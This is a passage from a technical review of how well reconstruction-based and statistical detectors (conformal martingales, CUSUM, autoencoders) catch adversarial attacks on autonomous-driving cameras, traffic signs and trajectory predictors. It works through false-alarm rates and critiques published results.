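| 0.1% | 36 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.04 | 0.8% |

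The area under the ROC curve averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but only very low false-alarm rates are practical in a car. Two detectors with the same area can have very different detection rates in that range, so an engineer cannot tell from the area alone whether a detector is usable.

### One attacked frame in a million

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. With $p$ for the share of frames under attack, $d$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, as before,

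$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose an attacker alters one frame in a million, and the detector catches 95% of altered frames and flags 1% of clean ones. A million frames then produce 0.95 real alarms on average and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,500 is real. Catching every altered frame would only raise this to about one in 10,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million frames, or one every 29 hours of driving.

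At 360 false alarms an hour, the car would spend much of its time in robust mode, and the normal mode would have little purpose.

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and counting single frames slightly understates the detector's performance. An attack that lasts five seconds covers 50 frames, and the detector doesn't need to catch all of them, so it is possible to trade some delay for fewer false alarms.

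### Several alarms in a row

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms occurred independently from frame to frame, three in a row would have a probability of $0.01^3$, or one in a million, and the rate would fall from 360 an hour to one in about 28 hours. The drawbacks are small by comparison. The alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds later, during which a car at 97 km/h travels about 5 m. The chance of flagging all of the first three attacked frames is $0.95^3$, or 86%, and a longer attack gives more chances to detect it.

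But consecutive frames are not independent. Low sun or a wet lens that raises the error on one frame will still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 1% of clean frames exceed the threshold, as before, but that the frame after a flagged one also exceeds it 90% of the time. False alarms then come in about 36 bursts an hour, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. The three-frame rule therefore gives about 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times as many as if frames were independent. Even requiring 20 flagged frames in a row, which delays the alarm by about two seconds, would leave about five false alarms an hour.

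### Ranks instead of raw scores

Counting flagged frames also discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times higher. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rely on ranks, keeps more of it. The designer stores the scores $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ of $n$ clean calibration frames. For a new frame with score $\alpha$, the conformal p-value is

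$$p = \frac{1 + \lvert\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}\rvert}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that the frame is unusual compared with the calibration frames. If 11 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new frame's score, the p-value is 12/1000, or 0.012.

The method assumes that the new frame and the calibration frames are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any autoencoder, so a bad autoencoder misses more attacks but does not cause extra false alarms.

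Cai and Koutsoukos used such p-values with a VAE in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). They point out that a small p-value may mean that the frame is a rare example of normal data, that it comes from a different distribution, or that the data violated the method's assumptions from the start.

The formula in Cai and colleagues' emergency-braking detector leaves out the two ones. This makes almost no difference with a large calibration set, except that a frame stranger than every calibration frame gets a p-value of exactly zero. The next step divides by a power of the p-value, so for such a frame it would divide by zero.

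### Betting on low p-values

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes how to combine p-values over time by treating them as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each frame that its p-value will be low. After the frame, the capital is multiplied by a betting function, for example

$$f_\kappa(p) = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\kappa(p_i).$$

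The average of $f_\kappa$ over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the bet is therefore fair and the expected capital never changes. Such a process is called a martingale. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the factor is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so the gambler wins when the p-value is below 0.25 and loses when it is above.

In the following run, an attack begins at the fourth frame. The last column shows a variant that restarts the bet whenever its capital drops below 1.

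| Frame | p-value | Factor | Capital since the start | Capital with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2, clean | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 3, clean | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 4, attacked | 0.02 | 3.54 | 1.05 | 3.54 |
| 5, attacked | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.27 | 17.7 |
| 6, attacked | 0.005 | 7.07 | 37.3 | 125 |
| 7, attacked | 0.01 | 5.00 | 186 | 625 |

A result known as Ville's inequality limits the false alarms of the version without restarts:

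$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

With a threshold of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the drive. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, and in this run it delays the alarm by only four frames.

The best value of $\kappa$ depends on how low the attack pushes the p-values, which the designer doesn't know. A common solution is to average the capital over many values of $\kappa$. Cai and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) points out that averaging true martingales preserves their guarantee, but averaging some related statistics does not.

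### After a long clean drive

The drawback of Ville's bound is that the gambler loses money on clean frames, which a seven-frame example is too short to show. Vovk warns that these losses grow exponentially. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per clean frame, so after one clean minute at ten frames a second it is around $10^{-50}$. An attack that multiplies the capital by 5 on every frame then needs 75 frames, or 7.5 seconds, to bring it up to 100. After a clean hour, the same attack would need more than seven minutes, which is too long for an emergency brake.

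The restarts solve this. They turn the bet into a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) procedure, which Page proposed in the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. The capital follows

$$C_n = f(p_n)\,\max(1,\, C_{n-1}),$$

so past losses never count and the detector is always ready for an attack that starts now. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is similar, but it adds a new stake of 1 at every frame instead of taking a maximum: $R_n = f(p_n)(R_{n-1} + 1)$.

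Both procedures have a weaker guarantee than Ville's. On clean data, the average number of frames before the first false alarm is at least the threshold $c$. At ten frames a second, a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of only ten seconds. Guaranteeing an hour takes a threshold of 36,000, and 100 hours takes 3.6 million. Raising the threshold delays detection only slightly when an attack multiplies the capital by 5 per frame. The capital then reaches 36,000 in seven frames and 3.6 million in ten, so a guarantee 100 times as strong delays the alarm by 0.3 seconds. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which compares the three rules on a wine dataset, sets the threshold at 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and a million for Shiryaev–Roberts.

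*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found that conformal methods, which don't need to know what an attack looks like, took about as long to react, at the same level of false alarms, as detectors with imprecise knowledge of the data before and after the change. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard versions can react slowly. The delay of the plain martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the clean stretch before the change, and the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can have delays of the order of $\sqrt{c}$, when about $\log c$ is possible.

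CUSUM has a problem when the designer averages over several bets, because dividing the current capital by an earlier value doesn't fully restart the average. After a long clean stretch, most of the remaining capital is in the smallest bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new average at every frame. In simulations where the mean of the data jumped by 1.2 standard deviations, their version of the plain martingale reacted up to about 350 times faster than the standard one, with the same 5% limit on the probability of any false alarm.

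They caution that a long average time to a false alarm doesn't rule out early ones, since a few very long quiet runs can raise the average. Their procedure also limits the probability of a false alarm within the first $m$ frames to $m/c$, where $c$ is the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 3.6 million, that probability is at most 1% in the first hour.

### Why driving video strains the guarantee

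All of these bounds require exchangeable data, and most of the theory assumes independent frames. Driving video is neither, because the order of the frames matters and the reconstruction error rises and falls with the scenery. If a car enters a short tunnel of a kind that was rare in the calibration set, every frame may have a p-value of about 0.02. Four such frames multiply the capital by 156, which crosses the threshold of 100 and raises a false alarm within 0.4 seconds. That threshold was supposed to limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% for the whole drive.

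Cai and colleagues try to avoid this by collecting evidence within a frame instead of across frames. Their detector draws $N$ copies of each frame, computes a p-value for each copy, and combines the p-values into a martingale value $M_t$. They argue that the p-values of a clean frame must be independent and uniform because the copies are independent. This argument is weak because the copies are independent only once the frame is fixed, and they all share its peculiarities. If a clean frame is harder to reconstruct than 99% of the calibration frames, all ten copies will probably have p-values near 0.01. The bet with $\kappa = 0.5$ would then multiply the capital by 5 for each copy, or by nearly ten million over one clean frame.

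Their detector does not rely on Ville's bound, however. It adds up the evidence over frames by

$$A_t = \max(0,\; A_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $A_t$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $\delta$ is a fixed amount that each frame's evidence must exceed before the sum can grow. The designer tunes both numbers on recorded data. This is a sensible piece of engineering, but its false-alarm rate is an empirical matter, and it holds only for roads and weather similar to those in the recordings.

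### SelfOracle and the fitted error curve

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) measured how such an alarm performs over many drives. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitors the camera images of a simulated car steered by a neural network and tries to predict when the car is about to crash or leave the road. They trained several kinds of autoencoder, including a VAE, on normal laps of three tracks.

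To set a threshold for rare false alarms, SelfOracle fits a smooth curve to the clean errors instead of counting the few largest ones. The curve is a Gamma distribution, which takes only positive values and has a long right tail:

$$g(e) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\, e^{\,a-1} \exp(-b\,e).$$

For one VAE, the fit gave $a = 15$ and $b = 392$, so the average error is 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. For a rate of one in a million, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.105, but that figure depends on the shape of the curve where there is hardly any data. The Gamma shape is also only approximate, since Stocco and colleagues derive it from normally distributed pixel errors with unequal variances.

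SelfOracle averages the errors of the last $k$ frames and compares the average with the threshold, so one odd frame has little effect. Stocco and colleagues found that the choice of $k$ made little difference between 4 and 15 frames (half a window).

They then ran 72 simulations with three steering networks, in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. They cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if its window ended at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the failure. The VAE's results were as follows.

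| Target false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Share of alarms in changed conditions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

Stocco and colleagues say the false-alarm rates in normal conditions confirm the Gamma fit. The measured rate was close to the 5% target, but that may be partly luck, because the fit describes single frames, while the test counted windows of averaged errors. At the 1% target, the measured rate was about a fifth of the target. An hour contains about 1,200 windows, so in good weather the 5% threshold would raise roughly 55 false alarms an hour and the 1% threshold two or three. They also tried lower targets, but the tool then predicted almost no failures.

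The area under the VAE's ROC curve was 0.924, even though about seven in ten alarms in changed conditions were false. A precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are right (precision) against the share of failures caught (recall), shows this problem better, and the area under it was only 0.320. Failures were also unusually common in this test, following about 6% of the windows. If they had been ten times rarer, only about 4% of alarms from the same detector and threshold would have been right.

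SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy, although Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the weather effects were designed to build up gradually. They tested no attacks. Heavy rain changes the entire image, while an attack may change it very little, so the 77% cannot be used to estimate how many attacks SelfOracle would catch. The false-alarm rates transfer better to attack detection because they depend only on clean driving.

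### Finding a change in forecasting errors

A detector can also monitor a stream of positions instead of images. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies CUSUM to the prediction error of trajectory predictors, which is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, instead of to reconstruction error. The detector therefore can't score a forecast until the road users have moved, and the full error of a three-second forecast is known only after three seconds.

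Their CUSUM compares two explanations of each error $\varepsilon_t$. If $f$ is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and $g$ the distribution after the change, the basic version is

$$W_t = \max\!\Big(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(\varepsilon_t)}{f(\varepsilon_t)}\Big),$$

with an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold. This is the same procedure as the restarted bet, written in logarithms and with a likelihood ratio as the betting function. It reacts faster than a conformal bet if $g$ is right, but the designer has to know $g$ in advance. Guo and Su suggest estimating it from incident logs and simulations. For attacks, this is a serious weakness, because the attacker decides what the errors look like.

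Guo and Su improve on this by noticing that familiar traffic alternates between periods of low error and periods of high error. These periods tend to be long on motorways and short in city traffic. Using a single distribution for both makes the detector too sensitive in difficult traffic and too slow to react in easy traffic. Their version estimates the current kind of period from the latest error, then uses a separate distribution and threshold for each kind.

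Across four switching patterns, this reduced the average detection delay from 10.9–15.3 time steps to 7.0–9.5, and the false-alarm rate from 0.18–0.22 to 0.12–0.15. Both fell by about a third. The paper's text gives different figures, such as an 87.1% shorter delay where its table shows 34.4%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The false-alarm rate is a bigger concern. Guo and Su define it as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so a rate of 0.12 means a false alarm about every eight steps. The same detector takes 8.2 steps to detect a real change. The table may use some other measure, but an alarm with the printed figures would not be usable. As with SelfOracle, the precision-recall areas are much lower than the ROC areas. On real traffic data, the improved detector had ROC areas of 0.934 and 0.948 for the two predictors tested, but precision-recall areas of only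 0.11 and 0.19.

### A probability that the model is right

An alarm is a yes-or-no signal, and a planner could make better use of a probability, which it can weigh against the costs of braking or driving on. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, convert reconstruction error into an estimate of the probability that an image classifier is right. They start from the inequality

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{right} \mid x, \text{familiar}) \times P(\text{familiar} \mid x),$$

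where "familiar" means that the image comes from the same distribution as the training data. The classifier's own confidence supplies the first factor. The reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ of an ordinary autoencoder supplies the second. For each class $c$, Pohland and Tomlin measure the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the error on held-out images. If $\hat p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $\hat c$ is its chosen class, the estimate is

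$$\hat\rho(x) = \hat p_{\hat c} \sum_c \hat p_c \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(x) - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $z$ shifts the point at which an error starts to look unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin choose it so that the average estimate on held-out images equals the classifier's actual accuracy there.

Suppose every class has a mean error of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, $z$ is 0, and the classifier is 90% confident. The estimate is then 0.90 for an image with an error of 0.04, 0.45 for an error of 0.08, and 0.02 for an error of 0.10.

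Pohland and Tomlin tested the method on simulated pictures of the moon, German speed-limit signs and photographs of a park. The unfamiliar images showed, respectively, astronauts and buildings, a speed limit absent from the training set, and a part of the park also absent from it. The table first compares these images with familiar ones that the classifier labelled correctly, then compares familiar images it labelled correctly with those it labelled incorrectly.

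| Dataset | ROC area, right vs unfamiliar | False alarms when catching 95% of unfamiliar images | ROC area, right vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.99 | 8% | 0.87 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.94 | 18% | 0.97 |
| Park | 0.98 | 3% | 0.58 |

The method detects unfamiliar images well. On the moon pictures, the best of eleven rival methods had a false-alarm rate of 37%. On the road signs, though, the classifier's raw confidence did as well as the new estimate and needs no autoencoder. At ten frames a second, even the 3% rate for the park would mean about 1,080 false alarms an hour.

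The last column shows a bigger problem. The score is supposed to be the probability of a right answer, but in the park it was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. The calibration also sets only the average estimate over familiar images, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the classifier will be right 70% of the time in fog, let alone under attack.

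Pohland and Tomlin did not test adversarial inputs, and their estimate may be unreliable on them. An attack can make a classifier very confident in the wrong class while hardly changing the reconstruction error, which makes both factors high and therefore the estimate too. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) proposes using a similar score as a probability in robot navigation. A planner that used the estimate this way would not slow down in response to such an attack.

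## How well reconstruction detectors find attacks on cameras and trajectories

When researchers tested reconstruction detectors on deliberate attacks instead of bad weather, the results ranged from no misses in 100 episodes to little better than guessing. Some of that variation arises because some tests were easier than others. Most of the studies also leave out at least one figure an engineer would need, usually the false-alarm rate or the detection delay.

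### Emergency braking

The best result, also one of the earliest, comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested their detector in 2020 on a simulated emergency-braking system. They trained the combined VAE and distance estimator on 8,160 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the speed, starting distance and amount of rain. On clean test images, the distance estimate was off by 0.40 m on average.

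Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same small step, depending on which change would push the estimate towards 100 m. The step was 0.02, or 2% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the run they describe, this caused the error of almost 20 m and the collision.

They then ran 100 clean episodes and 100 attacked ones, with each attack starting at a random time between 1 and 3 seconds into the episode. The detector raised no false alarms and missed no attacks at any of six settings, which differed only in delay.

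| Copies per frame | Allowance $\delta$ | Alarm threshold | Average delay | Distance covered at 97 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 frame (0.05 s) | 1.3 m |
| 5 | 7 | 23 | 4 frames (0.20 s) | 5.4 m |
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 4 frames (0.20 s) | 5.4 m |
| 10 | 12 | 80 | 6 frames (0.30 s) | 8.1 m |
| 20 | 18 | 120 | 3 frames (0.15 s) | 4.0 m |
| 20 | 20 | 280 | 9 frames (0.45 s) | 12.1 m |

The detector adds each frame's evidence to its running sum one frame late, so its shortest possible delay is one frame. At the first setting, a single attacked frame was enough to raise the alarm.

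Every setting scored perfectly, which suggests that the test was too easy to tell them apart. The clean run that Cai and colleagues describe lasts 7 seconds, so 100 such episodes contain about 12 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in 12 minutes, the true rate could still be up to about 15 an hour at 95% confidence. Every episode also shows a car approaching a stationary vehicle, so reconstruction errors on clean inputs probably vary much less than they would on real roads.

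Cai and colleagues tried only one attack strength and didn't compare their detector with any others. They also stopped each episode at the first alarm, so the results don't show whether the car could still have braked in time.

### Steering

*Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses an ordinary autoencoder to detect attacks on networks that steer directly from camera images. The detector flags an image as adversarial if the mean squared error between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.035.

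That threshold is high for a small attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the perturbation is unrelated to the copy's existing errors, the emergency-braking attack's 0.02 step would by itself add only about 1% of the threshold to the reconstruction error. To add 0.035, an attack would have to change every pixel by about 0.19, which anyone could see. A weaker attack can cross the threshold only if the clean image's error was already close to it or the attack also makes the copy less accurate.

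The paper's more useful contribution is to judge a detector partly by what happens to the driving. It defines four measures:

- The attack success rate is based on how often the attack changes the steering output.
- The true detection rate goes up by one for each attacked frame that the detector catches and down by one for each that it misses. Taken literally, catching 90 frames out of 100 gives a net score of 80.
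- The false detection rate counts attacked frames that stay below the threshold and also change the steering.
- The normal driving rate is the share of the drive under attack in which the steering does not deviate.

It makes sense to count a miss only when the steering changes, because a perturbation that doesn't affect the steering does no harm. But the name "false detection rate" is misleading, since it refers to missed attacks. None of the four measures counts alarms on clean images, so a detector that flagged every frame would get perfect true and false detection rates.

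The paper reports high accuracy and concludes that autoencoders can detect any type of perturbation, poisoning or evasion attack. That conclusion is far too strong, because it rests on four measures that don't account for false alarms, and work on traffic signs directly contradicts it.

### Traffic signs and small perturbations

Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, varied the attack strength $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1. They used about 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, resized to 50 × 50 pixels, and a classifier that labelled 98.8% of clean test images correctly. Besides FGSM, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps of the same kind and keeps the total change within a limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 25.5%.

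Martinović and colleagues used a convolutional autoencoder trained only on clean signs as the detector. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it caught 93.9% of attacked images, and 94.9% of the images it flagged had been attacked. If half the test images were attacked, its false-alarm rate was about 5%. They concede that detection does not work effectively at low values of $\varepsilon$.

This is hard to reconcile with the perfect score on emergency braking, where the same attack method had a strength of only 0.02. The difference has at least three possible explanations. First, the braking detector uses the distance estimate to build its copy, so a wrong estimate can spoil the copy even when the pixels have barely changed. Second, it combines evidence from several frames, while the sign detector judges single images. Third, the signs are real photographs that vary in blur, lighting and season, so clean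 images have a wide range of errors, and the error from a small attack can fall within that range. Neither study separates these effects, though the third probably matters a lot.

Martinović and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to repair images, using attacked images as inputs and the clean versions as targets. It raised the classifier's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points under FGSM, at $\varepsilon = 0.04$, and about 30 points under PGD, at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. They call the FGSM gain inadequate for automated vehicles, which seems right.

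A second autoencoder, meant to catch weaker attacks, reconstructs the feature maps from the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the image. These maps are the patterns of activity the network has extracted from the image by that stage. An attack has to change these features to change the label, and the classifier's layers amplify small changes to the image. The average difference between clean and attacked features was 5% at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 30% at 0.006, 81% at 0.02 and 176% at 0.1.

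The feature detector caught 72% of the weakest attacks and 100% of the strongest, but it also flagged about 70% of clean signs. Flagging 70% of images at random would catch about 70% of attacks, so the detector barely beat chance on the weakest ones. Its 100% rate on the strongest attacks shows some ability to separate them from clean images.

Martinović and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because a missed attack could make a car ignore a sign, while a false alarm only triggers a cautious response such as rerouting or asking a human for help. That argument would work if false alarms were rare, but a car that asked for help at seven out of ten signs would be unusable, and its passengers would presumably switch the detector off.

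### Features sent between devices

Some systems run the first layers of a network on a small device and send the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the connection can alter the features without touching the image. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) studied a detector for this attack in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, using image classifiers and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

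The attacker trains a VAE of their own on intercepted features. They encode a genuine set of features as $z_o$, pick a target code $z_t$, and decode a mixture of the two:

$$z_\nu = (1-\nu)\,z_o + \nu\,z_t .$$

A larger $\nu$ makes the wrong answer more likely but also makes the features easier to detect. The attacker knows neither the classifier nor the detector.

The defender's VAE, trained only on genuine features, gives two scores, the reconstruction error and the shift in the latent code. A radius rule on this pair caught 94.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. When Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of noise like those on a radio link, the detector still caught 95.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1%. In a separate test, noise of this kind changed the classifier's own accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points at all but the most extreme level.

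Their remedy relies on a difference in shape. Radio noise hits a few numbers very hard, while they expect the attack to change the features more broadly. If $R_i$ is the size of the copying error in coordinate $i$, the median absolute deviation is

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\big|\,R_i - \mathrm{median}(R)\,\big| .$$

For errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.1 and the sum of squares is 0.55. If a noise burst changes the last error to 5.0, the sum of squares rises to 25.3, but the MAD stays at 0.1. Yousefi and Debroy feed the median error, the MAD and the two original scores to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data and flags anything outside it.

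The next table shows the area under the ROC curve for VGG19, one of the three classifiers, with the split at its deepest tested layer and $\nu = 0.8$.

| Noise | Two original scores | With median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Severe | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Extreme | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The extra features help a lot under moderate noise, but under severe noise the detector at this layer is only slightly better than guessing. At three earlier layers, its area under the curve is at least 0.99 under the same severe noise. Yousefi and Debroy explain that deeper features let the attacker make more convincing fakes, which also produce more confident wrong answers, so the detector is weakest against the most dangerous attacks.

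The figures are also rather erratic. Under severe noise, the area at the deepest layer goes from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.85, 0.56 and 0.66 as $\nu$ rises from 0.2 to 1, although a stronger attack should be easier to detect. So differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little. The test set consists of separate images, so it can't be used to measure detection delay.

### Blur, ghost objects and interference

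None of these studies tests the latest driving systems. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two networks that drive directly from camera and laser-scanner data. The networks drove a 1,130 m route through dense traffic in CARLA. The attacker could not query the networks or see their parameters, and the other sensors worked normally.

The experiments used three attacks. The first uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, and was simulated by blurring the images. The second is a digital attack that adds patterns that object detectors mistake for objects, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 (probably on the usual scale of 0 to 255). The third uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture.

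The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores $100 \times 0.6^2 = 36$. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100.

| Attack on Transfuser | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
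| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |

The worst attacks cut the score by more than 99%, but very different drives can get the same score. Under constant blur, the car had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Under constant high interference, it got stuck after about 3 m without any offence. Attacking only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, was enough to cause collisions. A detector that waits for several suspicious frames in a row would never raise an alarm for such an attack.

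The individual scores are weak evidence because they appear to come from single runs, and the simulator has some randomness. Interfuser scored only 74.2 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and several attacks raised its score to 100.

The detector proposed in *AD²* classifies camera images without reconstructing them. It takes the left, centre and right images at two successive moments and reduces each to 64 numbers. One small transformer, a network that compares the parts of its input with one another, checks for disagreement between the overlapping views, and another checks for abrupt changes over time. A final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one route, and it correctly labelled all 4,450 test examples from another.

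Two of the four rival methods do use reconstruction error, though neither is an autoencoder. CoP and CoRP, from *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), take the features $z$ from a network's second-to-last layer, transform them with a fixed function $\Phi$, and project them onto a subspace fitted to normal data:

$$e(z) = \big\lVert\, U U^{\top}(\Phi(z) - \mu) - (\Phi(z) - \mu) \,\big\rVert .$$

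Here $\mu$ is the average of the transformed normal features and the columns of $U$ span the subspace. This is the plane example again, except that the plane lies in the space of transformed features.

| Method | Clean images labelled clean | Blur identified | Ghost objects identified | Interference identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP (reconstruction) | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CoRP (reconstruction) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
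| LAP4 (sharpness measure) | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet (trained classifier) | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD² (trained classifier) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is unfair to reconstruction, though its results look very poor. CoP and CoRP only score how unusual an input is, while the test requires assigning it one of four labels. They separated blurred images perfectly from the rest, but labeled nearly everything else, including the clean images, as "interference".

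Sahu and colleagues also report ROC areas of 0.5 for the two methods on ghost objects, the value expected from guessing. However, every area in their results for CoP, CoRP and CyberDet equals, to within rounding, the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-positive rate. That is the area one gets from a single set of final labels, and it does not measure how well the underlying score ranks the inputs. A plot of the transformed features gives a better reason to doubt these two methods, because it shows ghost objects and interference mixed in with the clean images and blur somewhat separate from them.

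The success in detecting blur may not carry over to a VAE that reconstructs pixels. Its reconstructions are blurry even when the input is sharp, so it may well reconstruct a blurred image more accurately than a sharp one. A detector that flags only large errors would then miss the attack.

The trained detectors also had a large advantage because they learned from examples of the same three attacks that Sahu and colleagues tested them on. A perfect score on a new route therefore doesn't show how AD² would handle a fourth attack. Even with no errors on 1,780 clean test examples, the true false-alarm rate could be about 0.17% per frame, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed attackers don't know about the detector.

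### Attacked trajectories

A detector for manipulated paths receives much less data than one for images. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave their detector 20 positions per vehicle, covering the past two seconds, plus the road map and the paths of nearby vehicles. The recordings came from Argoverse 1, which has more than 30,000 scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh, and Argoverse 2, which has longer and more complicated scenes from six cities.

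The attacker knows the prediction model and uses PGD to alter a vehicle's past positions. A random attack maximises the average error of the forecast in any direction. A directional attack pushes the forecast sideways, by maximising

$$D_t = (p_t - s_t)^{\top} R_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ the true one and $R_t$ a sideways unit vector. Jiao and colleagues kept only attacks that worked, with an average forecast error above 5 m for random attacks and a sideways error above 1.5 m for directional ones. They don't report how far the attacked positions moved, but say that the altered and original paths look very close to the human eye.

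Their reconstruction detector is an adversarial autoencoder, a relative of the VAE. Instead of a KL penalty, it trains a second network to tell the codes apart from samples of the desired distribution, and trains the encoder to fool that network. This makes it easier to give parts of the code different distributions. The encoder receives 128 features from a trained prediction network and outputs ten numbers:

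- Three give the driver's lateral intention, which is to go straight, move left or move right.
- One gives the driver's aggressiveness, based on the headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. It follows a log-normal distribution.
- Six follow a normal distribution and hold whatever else the decoder needs.

The training data supply the intention and headway, so the method needs no examples of attacks. A decoder rebuilds the path from the ten numbers, and a large error raises an alarm. The hope is that paths fitting no plausible intention will reconstruct badly.

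For comparison, Jiao and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled attacks, using contrastive learning. Its encoder learns to place normal scenes close together and attacked scenes far from them. For two normal scenes with codes $s_i$ and $s_j$, and attacked scenes with codes $a_1, \dots, a_M$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_i^{\top} s_j/\tau)}{\exp(s_i^{\top} s_j/\tau) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(s_i^{\top} a_m/\tau)} ,$$

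which is small when $s_i$ resembles $s_j$ more than it resembles any of the attacked scenes. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. An SVM then classifies the codes.

The table gives ROC areas, with precision-recall areas in brackets.

| Dataset and attack | One-class SVM on paths, no attack examples | Reconstruction, no attack examples | Contrastive, trained on the same attack |
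|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, random | 0.58 (0.36) | 0.81 (0.61) | 0.93 (0.86) |
| Argoverse 1, sideways | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.56) | 0.98 (0.96) |
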